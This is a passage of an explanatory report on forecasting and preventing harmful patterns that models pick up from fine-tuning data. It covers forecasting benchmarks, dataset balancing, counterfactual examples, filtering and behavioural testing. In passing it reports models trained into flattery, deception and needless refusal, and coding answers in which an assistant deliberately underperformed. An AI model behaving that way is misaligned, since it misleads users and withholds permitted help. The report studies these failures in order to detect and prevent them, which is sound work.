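Another cluster contained flattering answers to nonsensical or pseudo-profound ideas about physics. After training, the model praised users who proposed such ideas, but its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. The strangest cluster involved a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. The chosen responses described the scene in detail, and the rejected ones were refusals. After training, the model eagerly fulfilled such requests, a behavior few developers would think to test for.

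Goodfire argues that this ability to find unexpected behaviour is a reason to forecast instead of simply training a model and testing it. The cases support the argument, but most of them came from the prompt-specific view, whose forecasts are less accurate. The team also chose striking cases, so they don't show how often a highly ranked forecast is wrong. Goodfire did the research and is building the method into Silico, a platform it markets to developers, so replication by an independent group would be especially valuable.

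### Forecasting from earlier training runs

A developer who fine-tunes a commercial model through its maker's service can't see the model's hidden states. Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that works without them and a benchmark to test it. They fine-tuned 17 models on various selections from 32 datasets and measured 16 failures, such as flattery, deception and needless refusal. Ten datasets each contained one failure in one field, such as flattery in business advice, subtly enough that GPT-5 did not flag it as unsafe. Six contained only sound factual answers. The other 16 came from two real fine-tuning collections, and in ten of those 16 datasets the team replaced 10% to 50% of the examples with faulty ones.

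Each failure has 200 multiple-choice questions with exactly one bad answer. The team asked a model every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning and recorded how often it chose the bad answer. They count a failure as having emerged only if the rate rose by a statistically significant amount and by more than harmless fine-tuning tends to raise it in that model. The second condition sets a threshold of

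τ = μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rises after fine-tuning on the six sound datasets. The team chose K for each model so that harmless fine-tuning would cross the threshold at most 5% of the time. Suppose μ is 0.4 percentage points, σ is 0.3 and K is 2. The threshold is then 1.0 point, so a rise of 0.8 points does not count, even if it is statistically significant.

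The forecaster combines four signals:

- how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs on other data;
- how coherently the dataset pushes towards this failure;
- how strongly it pushes towards whichever of the 16 failures it favours most;
- how often the model already chooses the bad answer before training.

To produce the two scores for the dataset, GPT-5 searches through it, reads 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second model uses the report and some of the examples to score the dataset from 0 to 100 for each failure. A logistic regression, the same kind of formula that the pneumonia team used, then turns the signals into a probability p:

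log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96x₁ − 0.50x₂ + 2.40x₃ − 0.19x₄.

The x's are the four signals in the order listed, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% if both dataset scores are one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if the failure's frequency is too. The two dataset scores have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't separate their effects, and the negative weight on x₂ doesn't mean that pushing towards a failure makes it less likely. Dropping x₂ does not make the forecasts worse.

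Chen and colleagues fitted the regression on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets left out of the fitting. This imitates the situation of a developer about to train a new model on new data. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases (22%).

They scored the forecasts in two main ways. AUROC is the AUC used for the pneumonia models, here the chance that a case in which the failure emerged received a higher forecast than one in which it did not. It measures only the ranking, and a forecaster that halved all its probabilities would keep the same AUROC. The Brier score also checks the probabilities themselves. It is the average of

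(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 if the failure emerges and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| How common the failure is, alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| The same forecast of 22% for every case | 0.500 | 0.173 |

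The last row is calculated from the 22% rate. Frontier models that forecast directly from the examples reached an AUROC of at most 0.653, so they ranked cases worse than a forecaster that ignores the dataset and relies only on which failures are common. With the four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the regression, which suggests that the other models mainly lacked information. But its probabilities were so far off that its Brier score was worse than that of always predicting 22%.

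A forecast based only on how common a failure is will be the same for every dataset, so it cannot help a developer choose between datasets. When Chen and colleagues compared cases involving the same failure, forecasts using that signal alone scored exactly 0.5, while forecasts using all four signals scored about 0.79. The forecaster is therefore useful for screening because it reads the data. It is much less useful for distinguishing between models, since only the fourth signal, which is weak, depends on the model.

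The evidence covers only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of about 1,000 examples. The forecasts concern multiple-choice answers, and a model that picks a flattering answer from a list may not flatter users in conversation. For 15% of the failures counted as having emerged, excluding those from the sound datasets, the rate rose by less than one percentage point.

### What an alarm is worth

On a version of the test with equal numbers of cases in which the failure did and did not emerge, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. In practice most cases are harmless, which makes an alarm less reliable. Assume that the forecaster is right 70% of the time on both kinds of case, and take 1,000 cases with the benchmark's rate of 22%:

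| | Failure emerges | Failure does not emerge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 154 | 234 | 388 |
| No alarm | 66 | 546 | 612 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Only 154 of the 388 alarms (about 40%) are correct. The benchmark also contains many datasets that researchers deliberately made faulty. If the failure emerged in only 5% of a developer's cases, about 11% of the alarms would be correct.

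Alarms are therefore more useful for choosing which datasets to examine first than for choosing which to discard. In the 22% example, an alarm raises the chance of a failure from 22% to 40%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to 11%, which is still too high for a developer to skip testing after training.

### Pilot runs on a small model

The older alternative to these methods is a pilot run, in which developers train a smaller model on the data, or the intended model on a sample of it, and test the result. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that pilot runs help. When they gave three frontier models a table of results from weaker models fine-tuned on the same dataset, the AUROC of the frontier models' forecasts rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model in the table, and adding more than about seven did not help.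 One or two pilot runs may therefore be enough, although even with the full table the forecasts scored lower than the logistic regression, which used no results from that dataset.

The benchmark also indicates how much a pilot on a different model can miss. Across the cases used for fitting, the type of failure and the dataset together accounted for about 41% of the variation in whether a failure emerged. The other 59% depended on which model was trained, or was noise. Earlier results also varied by model. Small models tend to forget rare patterns, and training on the same insecure code misaligns some models but not others. A problem found in a pilot is therefore a strong warning, but finding no problem in a small model is only mildly reassuring.

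If another model wrote the training data, the pilot run should start from the same parameters as the model the developer intends to train. Subliminal learning rarely passes traits between different models, so a pilot on some other small model would probably not reveal a trait inherited through the data.

A pilot has the great advantage of producing an actual model, which developers can question freely and examine with any method. It may also be quick. On a single processor, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the panda data in 42 minutes and made their forecast in about seven. For a job of that size, a developer might as well train the intended model and test it. Forecasts save more time and compute when training runs are large or when there are many candidate datasets to compare.

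| Method | What it requires | Type of training | Can it reveal a pattern nobody listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the data's average activity | Access to hidden states | Fine-tuning | No |
| Comparing concepts | Access to hidden states, paired responses | Preference training | Yes |
| Logistic regression on four signals | Results of many earlier training runs | Supervised fine-tuning | No |
| Pilot run | A model to train | Any | Only if the tests are open-ended |

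For preference data, comparing concepts is the best starting point, because it can reveal unexpected patterns and points to the examples behind them. A pilot can then show whether the most worrying patterns affect behaviour. For supervised fine-tuning, a developer with many candidate datasets can use the four signals to decide which to pilot first. Adding the data's average activity is better suited to checking a specific suspicion about data from a single source, and its forecasts are too unreliable to rule out problems in a dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its responses during training, so of these methods, only a pilot can provide responses to analyse before the full run.

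## Designing a dataset to prevent a pattern, and how far that works

Once developers have identified an unwanted pattern through inspection or forecasting, they can change the data before training. They can reweight examples, write new ones, delete some, filter by content or collect data from other sources. These methods tend to work when someone can name the pattern and find or write examples that contradict it.

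### Balancing groups

Researchers often test such methods on Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. Researchers call each combination of bird type and background a group, and they judge a model by its accuracy on the group it handles worst, called worst-group accuracy.

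To balance the groups by reweighting, a developer gives all four the same total weight. If the dataset has N pictures and a group has n, each picture in that group gets the weight

w = N / (4n).

*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts for the 4,795 training pictures, and the weights follow from them:

| Group | Pictures | Weight of each picture | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 1,199 |
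| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.51 | 1,199 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.41 | 1,199 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 1,199 |

One waterbird on land now counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Before reweighting, a rule that uses only the background is right for 95% of the training pictures. Afterwards it is right for 50% of the total weight, which is no better than guessing. Giving landbirds and waterbirds half the weight each would leave the rule as accurate as before, because 95% of each kind have the matching background.

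The alternative is subsampling, in which the developer keeps the same number of pictures from every group. The smallest group has 56 pictures, so the balanced dataset has 224 and the developer throws away 95% of the data.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on Waterbirds and three other datasets. One was the set of celebrity photographs in which few blonde people are men. Another was MultiNLI, where words such as "no" and "never" suggest a contradiction. The last, CivilComments, asks whether online comments are toxic, and comments that mention a group such as women or Muslims are more often labelled toxic. The table also includes group DRO, a more complicated method that keeps adjusting the weights during training to favour groups with high error. The figures are worst-group accuracy:

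| Method | Celebrity hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups subsampled | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Balancing groups helped on all four datasets and usually matched group DRO. The exception was MultiNLI, where balancing gained only one or two points and group DRO gained ten. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because the negation words, which appear in about 7% of the training pairs, help with only a small share of the sentence pairs.

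The team recommends trying subsampling first, because training is faster and stays stable even over long runs. Reweighting can stop working if training goes on too long because, as Sagawa and colleagues explained earlier, a large network memorises the few heavily weighted examples and keeps using the shortcut for everything else.

Balancing can lower accuracy on familiar data. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), subsampling raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.7% to 88.1%, but average accuracy on the original mix of pictures fell from 98.1% to 92.0%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often users will send the rare kinds of picture. The 17.4-point gain in worst-group accuracy is much larger than the 3.6 points in the table above, mainly because the unbalanced models of Idrissi and colleagues already had much higher worst-group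 accuracy. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples used to choose between models.

Choosing models by worst-group accuracy requires group labels. When the team chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who can label backgrounds for only a few hundred pictures should therefore label the validation set first.

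Changing the weights of training examples can also influence which of two equally accurate rules a model learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small networks to classify sequences of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are as many opening as closing brackets, so they differ on a sequence like ")(". Wang and Murfet estimated how each training sequence affected the complexity of each rule, meaning how precisely a network must set its parameters to follow it. They then changed the weights of the sequences that affected the two rules most differently, which changed the share of networks that learned each rule.

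The theory behind this experiment treats training as a competition between accuracy and simplicity. Let A be the intended rule and B a shortcut, with average losses (errors on the training data) L and complexities λ. After n examples,

log(odds of A over B) ≈ n·(L_B − L_A) − (λ_A − λ_B)·log n.

Suppose the shortcut is simpler by 0.5 and there are 10,000 examples. If both rules fit equally well, the odds are 100 to 1 against the intended rule. If a few counterexamples raise the shortcut's average loss by 0.001, the odds become about 220 to 1 in favour of the intended rule. The loss term grows with the number of examples, n, while the simplicity term grows only with log n, so in a large dataset even rare counterexamples should be enough to favour the intended rule.

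In actual training, however, Shah and colleagues found that their networks kept a simple rule that was 95% accurate even though perfect but more complex rules were available. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between this theory and ordinary training is a hypothesis, and their bracket task is tiny. Their method also requires the developer to know both rules in advance.

### Adding edited counterexamples

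If the data contain few counterexamples, people can write them. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. A worker might change "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and a rating of three stars to eight. The researchers paid 65 cents per revision, and the whole study, which also covered sentence pairs from SNLI, cost $10,778.

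The edits balance every feature that the workers leave unchanged. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 100 negative reviews and 50 positive ones. If the edited versions keep the word, they add 100 positive and 50 negative reviews, so "horror" appears in 150 of each in the combined dataset and no longer predicts the label. Nobody has to list the word in advance, whereas group balancing requires a label for each feature.

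Kaushik and colleagues trained a small language network on 1,707 original reviews, on their edited versions, and on both:

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on reviews edited to change only the sentiment. Training on both original and edited reviews fixed this, although the combined set was also twice as large. BERT, a larger pretrained model, did better on edited reviews even without the extra data. For SNLI, a model given only the hypotheses was barely better than chance after training on the combined data, so the edits had removed most of the clues that let a model predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

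Edits can also teach a model to ignore useful evidence. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), by Joshi and He, sets this out formally. Let a genuine sign of sentiment have the average value +μ in positive reviews and −μ in negative ones. A complete edit moves it to the other side when the label changes. But workers often change only the most obvious words. If they leave this sign alone, half of the negative reviews in the combined data have it at −μ and the other half at +μ, so its average is

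(−μ + μ) / 2 = 0,

and the same is true of the positive reviews. For example, if workers replace "terrible" with "wonderful" but leave in "I walked out halfway through", the model learns that walking out says nothing about whether the reviewer liked the film. The same balancing that removes "horror" as a clue also removes every genuine clue the workers forgot to edit.

Later results were mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that the edited pairs helped no more than the same number of ordinary new pairs, and could make models worse on difficult test examples. If an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, the money may be better spent on new examples. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), training on reviews rewritten by a language model improved accuracy on most unfamiliar datasets more than training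 on the crowd workers' edits did, but the crowd workers' edits still worked better for tests that people had edited in the same way.

Edited data can also lower accuracy on familiar examples, although *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) reports higher accuracy after adding 20,892 machine-made image-caption pairs. Removing the pairs that human checkers found mislabelled made little difference to performance on unfamiliar data.

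### A model that denied true inventions

Murray and colleagues tested two remedies, deletion and counterexamples, on a fault in Tülu 3, an open language model whose developers released all its training data. One of its fine-tuning datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to disagree with users when they are wrong. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers reject the claim. The model also learned to reject true claims in the same format, for example denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

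A model could answer all 250 prompts correctly from the form of the question alone, because no example used that form with a true claim. To test whether the data had caused the fault, the researchers retrained the model with different numbers of rejected false claims and accepted true ones. The model denied fewer true inventions when they either removed the rejections or added true cases. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the changes reduced the fault without losing the behaviour the developers wanted.

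The 250 examples were only part of the cause. When the researchers left out the whole dataset about disagreeing with users, the model became less likely overall to contradict users. A developer who had adjusted only the invention questions would have missed this interaction.

The researchers ran a cleaner test with a stock phrase. Over 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples are math problems in two numbered parts, and 93% of the answers end with "I hope it is correct". The researchers varied how many of these examples had the phrase and how many had the same answer without it. The trained model used the phrase more often when a larger share of the examples had it, and never used it when the data did not contain it.

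Developers should not count on later training to remove such faults. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu 3's unintended patterns and weakened others, but generally did not eliminate them. Patterns from the same fine-tuning data also appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

### Removing or repeating examples according to difficulty

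The methods so far require someone to know about the pattern. An alternative is to use simple models to find the examples that a shortcut can solve. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, tests them on the examples left out, and deletes the examples they most often get right. It then repeats the process on the rest. Filtering SNLI this way lowered a strong language model's accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well.

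The fall suggests that the model's original score depended partly on clues that AFLite had removed. AFLite is useful for making harder tests, but it is riskier for preparing training data because it deletes easy examples, whether they contain a shortcut or are clear cases of the intended task. It also tends to keep wrongly labelled examples, since their labels are hard to predict.

In *Just Train Twice*, a developer trains a model briefly, then trains a new model on the same dataset but with several copies of each example the first model got wrong. The method needs labels for backgrounds or other features only in the validation set.

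The 1,000 pictures of cows and camels show why it can work. The background gives the right label in 950 of them and the shape in 900. Suppose the brief first model learns the background rule, so its mistakes are the 50 pictures where the background is wrong. The shape is right in 45 of these. If the developer includes each of the 50 pictures 19 times, the new dataset has 1,900 entries:

| Rule | Original data | After repeating the mistakes |
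|---|---|---|
| Background | 950 / 1,000 = 95% | 950 / 1,900 = 50% |
| Shape | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | (855 + 855) / 1,900 = 90% |

Including them three times would be enough to make shape the more accurate rule. But the method depends on which mistakes the first model makes. If it learns a mixture of background and shape, or if many of its mistakes are on mislabeled examples, the second model learns something else from the repeated examples.

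Results vary accordingly. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.7% to 86.2%, nearly as good as subsampling with group labels. Idrissi and colleagues found almost no gain on average across their four datasets, with 74.1% compared with 73.5% for ordinary training. Simply reweighting the classes reached 76.2% and took about half as long to train.

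### Collecting from more sources

Adding data sources helps when each one breaks a correlation that the others share. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates two kinds of correlation, and new sources can remove the kind that data collection created, such as the photographer's signature on waterbird pictures. A second photographer would still find most waterbirds near water, so the developer has to look for waterbirds on land to break that link.

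New sources can also create correlations. If every X-ray in a dataset comes from one hospital and has the same scanner mark, the mark cannot help a model predict pneumonia until the developer adds a second hospital with a different mark and a different pneumonia rate. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, unequal pneumonia rates between the training hospitals made models worse at an unfamiliar hospital, even though the number of training hospitals stayed the same. The developer therefore needs to compare how often each label occurs in each source, as well as count the sources.

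The same thing happens when developers of a language model add a dataset with its own style. One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Murray and colleagues found that 23% of the dataset's prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. 65% of its answers use an algebra programming library that Tülu 3 cannot access. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematical questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more often. It made up the library's results, many of them wrong, and its accuracy fell.

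Before adding such a dataset, a developer could rewrite some of the prompts in LaTeX and pair them with answers that do not use the library, or add LaTeX to prompts from other sources. Murray and colleagues did not test this remedy for LaTeX, but it follows the same logic as adding true inventions.

### Filtering by content

Content filters delete examples because of their subject or because of how the assistant behaves in them. Filtering by subject can work well when the aim is to keep knowledge out of a model. In 2025 Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that this reduced the part of a model's score above chance by 33% on questions about such weapons, without noticeable harm to its useful abilities. The reduction may be smaller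 than it sounds. Guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so a model that scored 34% before filtering would score about 31% after it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a gap in knowledge lasts. The team pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted efforts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so the filter had removed the facts without removing the ability to reason about them.

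An unintended pattern is harder to filter out, because it may not be tied to any one subject. Chen and colleagues tried using their forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset. All 1,000 had already passed OpenAI's safety filter. In each round, they forecast which failures the data would cause, then used a classifier to delete conversations that showed those failures. They stopped when no forecast was above the level expected from harmless data, which left 756 conversations.

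The team then fine-tuned several models and measured how much more often they chose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions than before training. As a control, they also deleted 244 conversations at random. The table gives the average increase in percentage points:

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
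| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced the increase on all three models with a random control, and on a fourth without one, but random deletion reduced it more on GPT-4.1. Random deletion also doubled the increase on one model and nearly halved it on another, which suggests that small changes to the data can matter as much as careful selection. Chen and colleagues consider a half-point change too small to affect behaviour, and only the reduction on Qwen3.5-4B was well above that.

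The benefit was even less clear in open conversation. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one model holds long test conversations with another (described in the next section). GPT-5.5 held the conversations and rated how concerning the tested model's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. Even with 1,500 conversations for each version, the difference of 0.04 between the unfiltered and filtered versions was indistinguishable from zero.

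One reason may be that UltraChat had little wrong with it. When the researchers replaced 10% of the conversations with flattering business advice, filtering cut the increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers by 26% on one model and 59% on another. Filters also miss less obvious failures. In a dataset with known faults, a classifier found only 2% of the coding answers in which the assistant deliberately underperformed, and 21% with the forecasts. A filter that detects visible signs of a trait cannot stop subliminal learning, in which the data has no such signs.

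### Too many correlations, and new shortcuts

Gardner and colleagues flagged so many words in SNLI that complete balancing looks hopeless. With 20 yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label, there are 2²¹ groups, or about 2.1 million, so a dataset of a million examples would leave more than half empty. Balancing each feature separately is easier, but it leaves patterns that depend on combinations of features, such as the preference for lists in English and against them in French. Balancing every combination would also remove patterns the model needs to learn, such as that "not good" is negative.

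The argument is sound against balancing every feature but much weaker against balancing a few chosen ones. Many correlations that a statistical test flags have little effect on the trained model, so developers can leave those alone. Edited counterexamples also balance many features at once, if the editors change all the genuine clues.

Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were linked to the type of car. Methods that reduced a model's reliance on one clue often increased its reliance on the other.

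Reweighting can magnify accidental patterns in small groups. Suppose that 40 of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set carried a photographer's signature, and no other picture did. Before balancing, the signature would appear on 40 of the 1,113 waterbird pictures, or 3.6%. After balancing, waterbirds on land would make up half of the waterbirds' total weight, so signed pictures would make up 36% of it. This tenfold increase would make the signature more useful to a model for identifying waterbirds, even though the developer had only tried to remove the link between bird type and background.

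This does not always happen. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from their artificial data, the networks learned complex features that were perfectly accurate. The result depends on which feature is next easiest to use, so after each fix a developer needs to repeat the tests for other known shortcuts, including tests the model had passed.

Bias can also survive balancing because the labels capture only part of what is in the data. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), researchers balanced image datasets so that each labelled object or activity appeared equally often with men and with women. The trained models still linked the labels with gender as strongly as models trained on unbalanced data, probably because the images contained unlabelled things associated with gender that a model could use.

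Waterbirds, an apparent counterexample, is a favourable case because its makers pasted the backgrounds in and knew which background each picture had. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, the ordinary models averaged 88.1% accuracy on Waterbirds when all groups counted equally but only 70.7% on the worst group, and subsampling narrowed this gap from 17 points to two. In ordinary photographs, by contrast, a lake comes with reeds, reflections and a certain light, and a label for "water" covers only part of this.

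### What the data cannot separate or does not contain

Developers sometimes try to delete the unwanted information. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) suggests this may be impossible. Networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, although doctors cannot. They could do so even after the researchers heavily degraded the images, and differences such as body size did not explain the result. There was no mark to crop out, and blurring the images enough to hide race would also hide signs of disease.

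A developer can balance the training data without removing information about race, by making disease equally common in every racial group. Race alone then no longer predicts the label in that data. If the rates differ among future patients, the model's estimated risks will be wrong for them until someone adjusts the estimates. The developer still has to test for differences in error between groups, because a model that can recognise race might use it in combination with other information.

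The most basic limit is that data from one setting cannot settle which relationships will hold in another. Bell and Wang note that a common test of causation is to change one thing and see whether another changes, but training data is usually a fixed snapshot, so nobody can make the change. Weighting also cannot supply a case that is missing from the data. If the Waterbirds training set had no waterbirds on land, n would be zero for that group and its weight, N / (4n), would be undefined.

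People can sometimes supply the missing case from their own knowledge. A crowd worker knows how a review would read if its author had liked the film. A doctor cannot say as confidently what would happen to an asthmatic pneumonia patient sent home without intensive care, which is the case missing from the pneumonia records. Reweighting the hospital's asthmatic patients would not help, because nearly all of them had received the treatment that protected them. The developer would need to get data from a place that treats such patients differently or correct the model by hand using medical judgement.

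### Patterns that someone can name

Despite these limits, developers can often fix a pattern once they can describe it. In the invention fault that Murray and colleagues described, the model rejects any claim phrased as a question about when someone invented something. From that description, they knew to add true claims in the same form, and they knew what to measure afterwards. Writing such examples requires no new theory and costs little.

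Examples added to prevent a pattern should keep the suspected trigger but vary the subject. If a developer added only true claims about inventions, the model might go on denying true claims about discoveries or books. The tests should therefore include subjects that the examples left out. They should also check the behaviour that the original data was meant to teach, as Murray and colleagues did with false claims.

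This approach can't prevent two kinds of pattern. Faults caused by the reward have to be fixed by changing the scoring, because the model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning. Developers also can't write counterexamples to a pattern they haven't noticed, so they have to search the trained model for unexpected behaviour as well.

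## Searching a trained model's behaviour for unknown patterns

Developers can test for a suspected pattern by changing the relevant feature of an input, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how the output changes. They can search for patterns nobody suspects by looking for what the model's known errors have in common, using a program to write thousands of test prompts, having another model play the user in a long conversation, or comparing the model with an earlier version.

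### Changing one feature at a time

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method for organising such tests of language software. The tester lists abilities the model should have, such as understanding negation, and writes tests for each. Some tests are simple cases with a known answer. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city's name with another in a review, and checks that the output stays the same. In a directional test, the change should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "I hated it" to a review should not make the model rate it as more positive. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

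Murray and colleagues ran an invariance test on Tülu 3. They rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction tasks in the model's fine-tuning data, adding headings such as "Context:" but not asking for a short answer. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The same change had little effect on Qwen2-7B, a model trained on other data, which makes it less likely that the new style simply made the questions harder.

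The same team found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They reworded a similar question many times and asked each version 20 times:

| Question | Answers of "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |
| Is 2.0+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5.0=7? | 5% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |

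The answer clearly depends on the wording, but the team could not find a rule explaining which wordings had this effect. A tester who tried only "Is it true that 2+5=7?" would have concluded that the model had no problem with sums. One-feature tests therefore need several wordings of the same question, including the plainest one.

Some features of an input, such as the age of the patient in an X-ray, can't be edited while leaving everything else unchanged. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, changed the model instead. They trained a series of networks to predict both a diagnosis and the patient's age, and varied how much information about age the shared part of the network contained. If the difference in performance between age groups rises and falls with that information, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.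 They applied the test to radiology and dermatology and found cases where a shortcut was not responsible for the unfairness, so removing information about age would not have helped. The test requires retraining the model many times, so an outside auditor usually can't run it.

### Grouping a model's errors

Slice discovery starts from a model's mistakes and tries to find slices on which the model does badly, without anyone labelling the slices first. A slice is a group of examples with something in common, such as photographs of cows on sand.

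Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a method of this kind, which they describe in *Domino*. It uses a separate network that turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar lists. Domino then sorts the pictures into slices so as to make this product large for each picture:

p(slice) × p(picture's numbers | slice) × [p(label | slice) × p(prediction | slice)]^γ.

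Domino groups pictures into the same slice if they look alike and share a label and a prediction. For example, it would group pictures of cows on sand that the model classifies as camels. A larger γ gives more weight to the type of error and less to whether the pictures look alike. Finally, Domino searches a list of phrases for the one closest to the slice, which might be "a cow on a beach".

The team tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice a model handled badly. It identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues later found that these methods' success depends on how many weak slices a model has and which features define them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 people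 40 slices from two leading methods and asked where the model was likely to fail. The slices helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but people had trouble turning a set of pictures into a correct hypothesis. Anyone who uses these methods should therefore collect new pictures that fit the hypothesis and check that the model fails on them too.

Slice discovery can only group errors that occur in the test set. If the test set has no images of cows on sand, the method can't find the model's errors on them. It also needs a correct answer for every example, and open conversation rarely has one.

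### SURF, a search over kinds of prompt

Murray and colleagues built SURF to search for failures in language models without a fixed test set. It only needs to send prompts and read answers, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model. The person running SURF supplies a written standard that describes one kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and gives examples of severe, moderate and harmless cases.

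SURF does not edit prompts directly. It searches over attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". The team extracted theirs from the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes for each new prompt, at random in the first round and by weight afterwards.
2. Have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them, typically producing 360 prompts a round.
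3. Send the prompts to the model being tested.
4. Have a grader score each answer from 0 to 100 against the standard, where a score above 70 means a clear failure.
5. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from this and all earlier rounds, and recalculate the weights.

The weight of an attribute a is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it:

w(a) = Σ sⱼ, over every kept prompt j with attribute a.

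Suppose SURF has kept three prompts: a short question about a date, which scored 90; a short question about law, which scored 80; and a question in Russian about law, which scored 40. "Short" then has a weight of 170, "law" 120, "date" 90 and "Russian" 40. Dividing each weight by the total of 420 gives probabilities of about 40%, 29%, 21% and 10% for the next draw.

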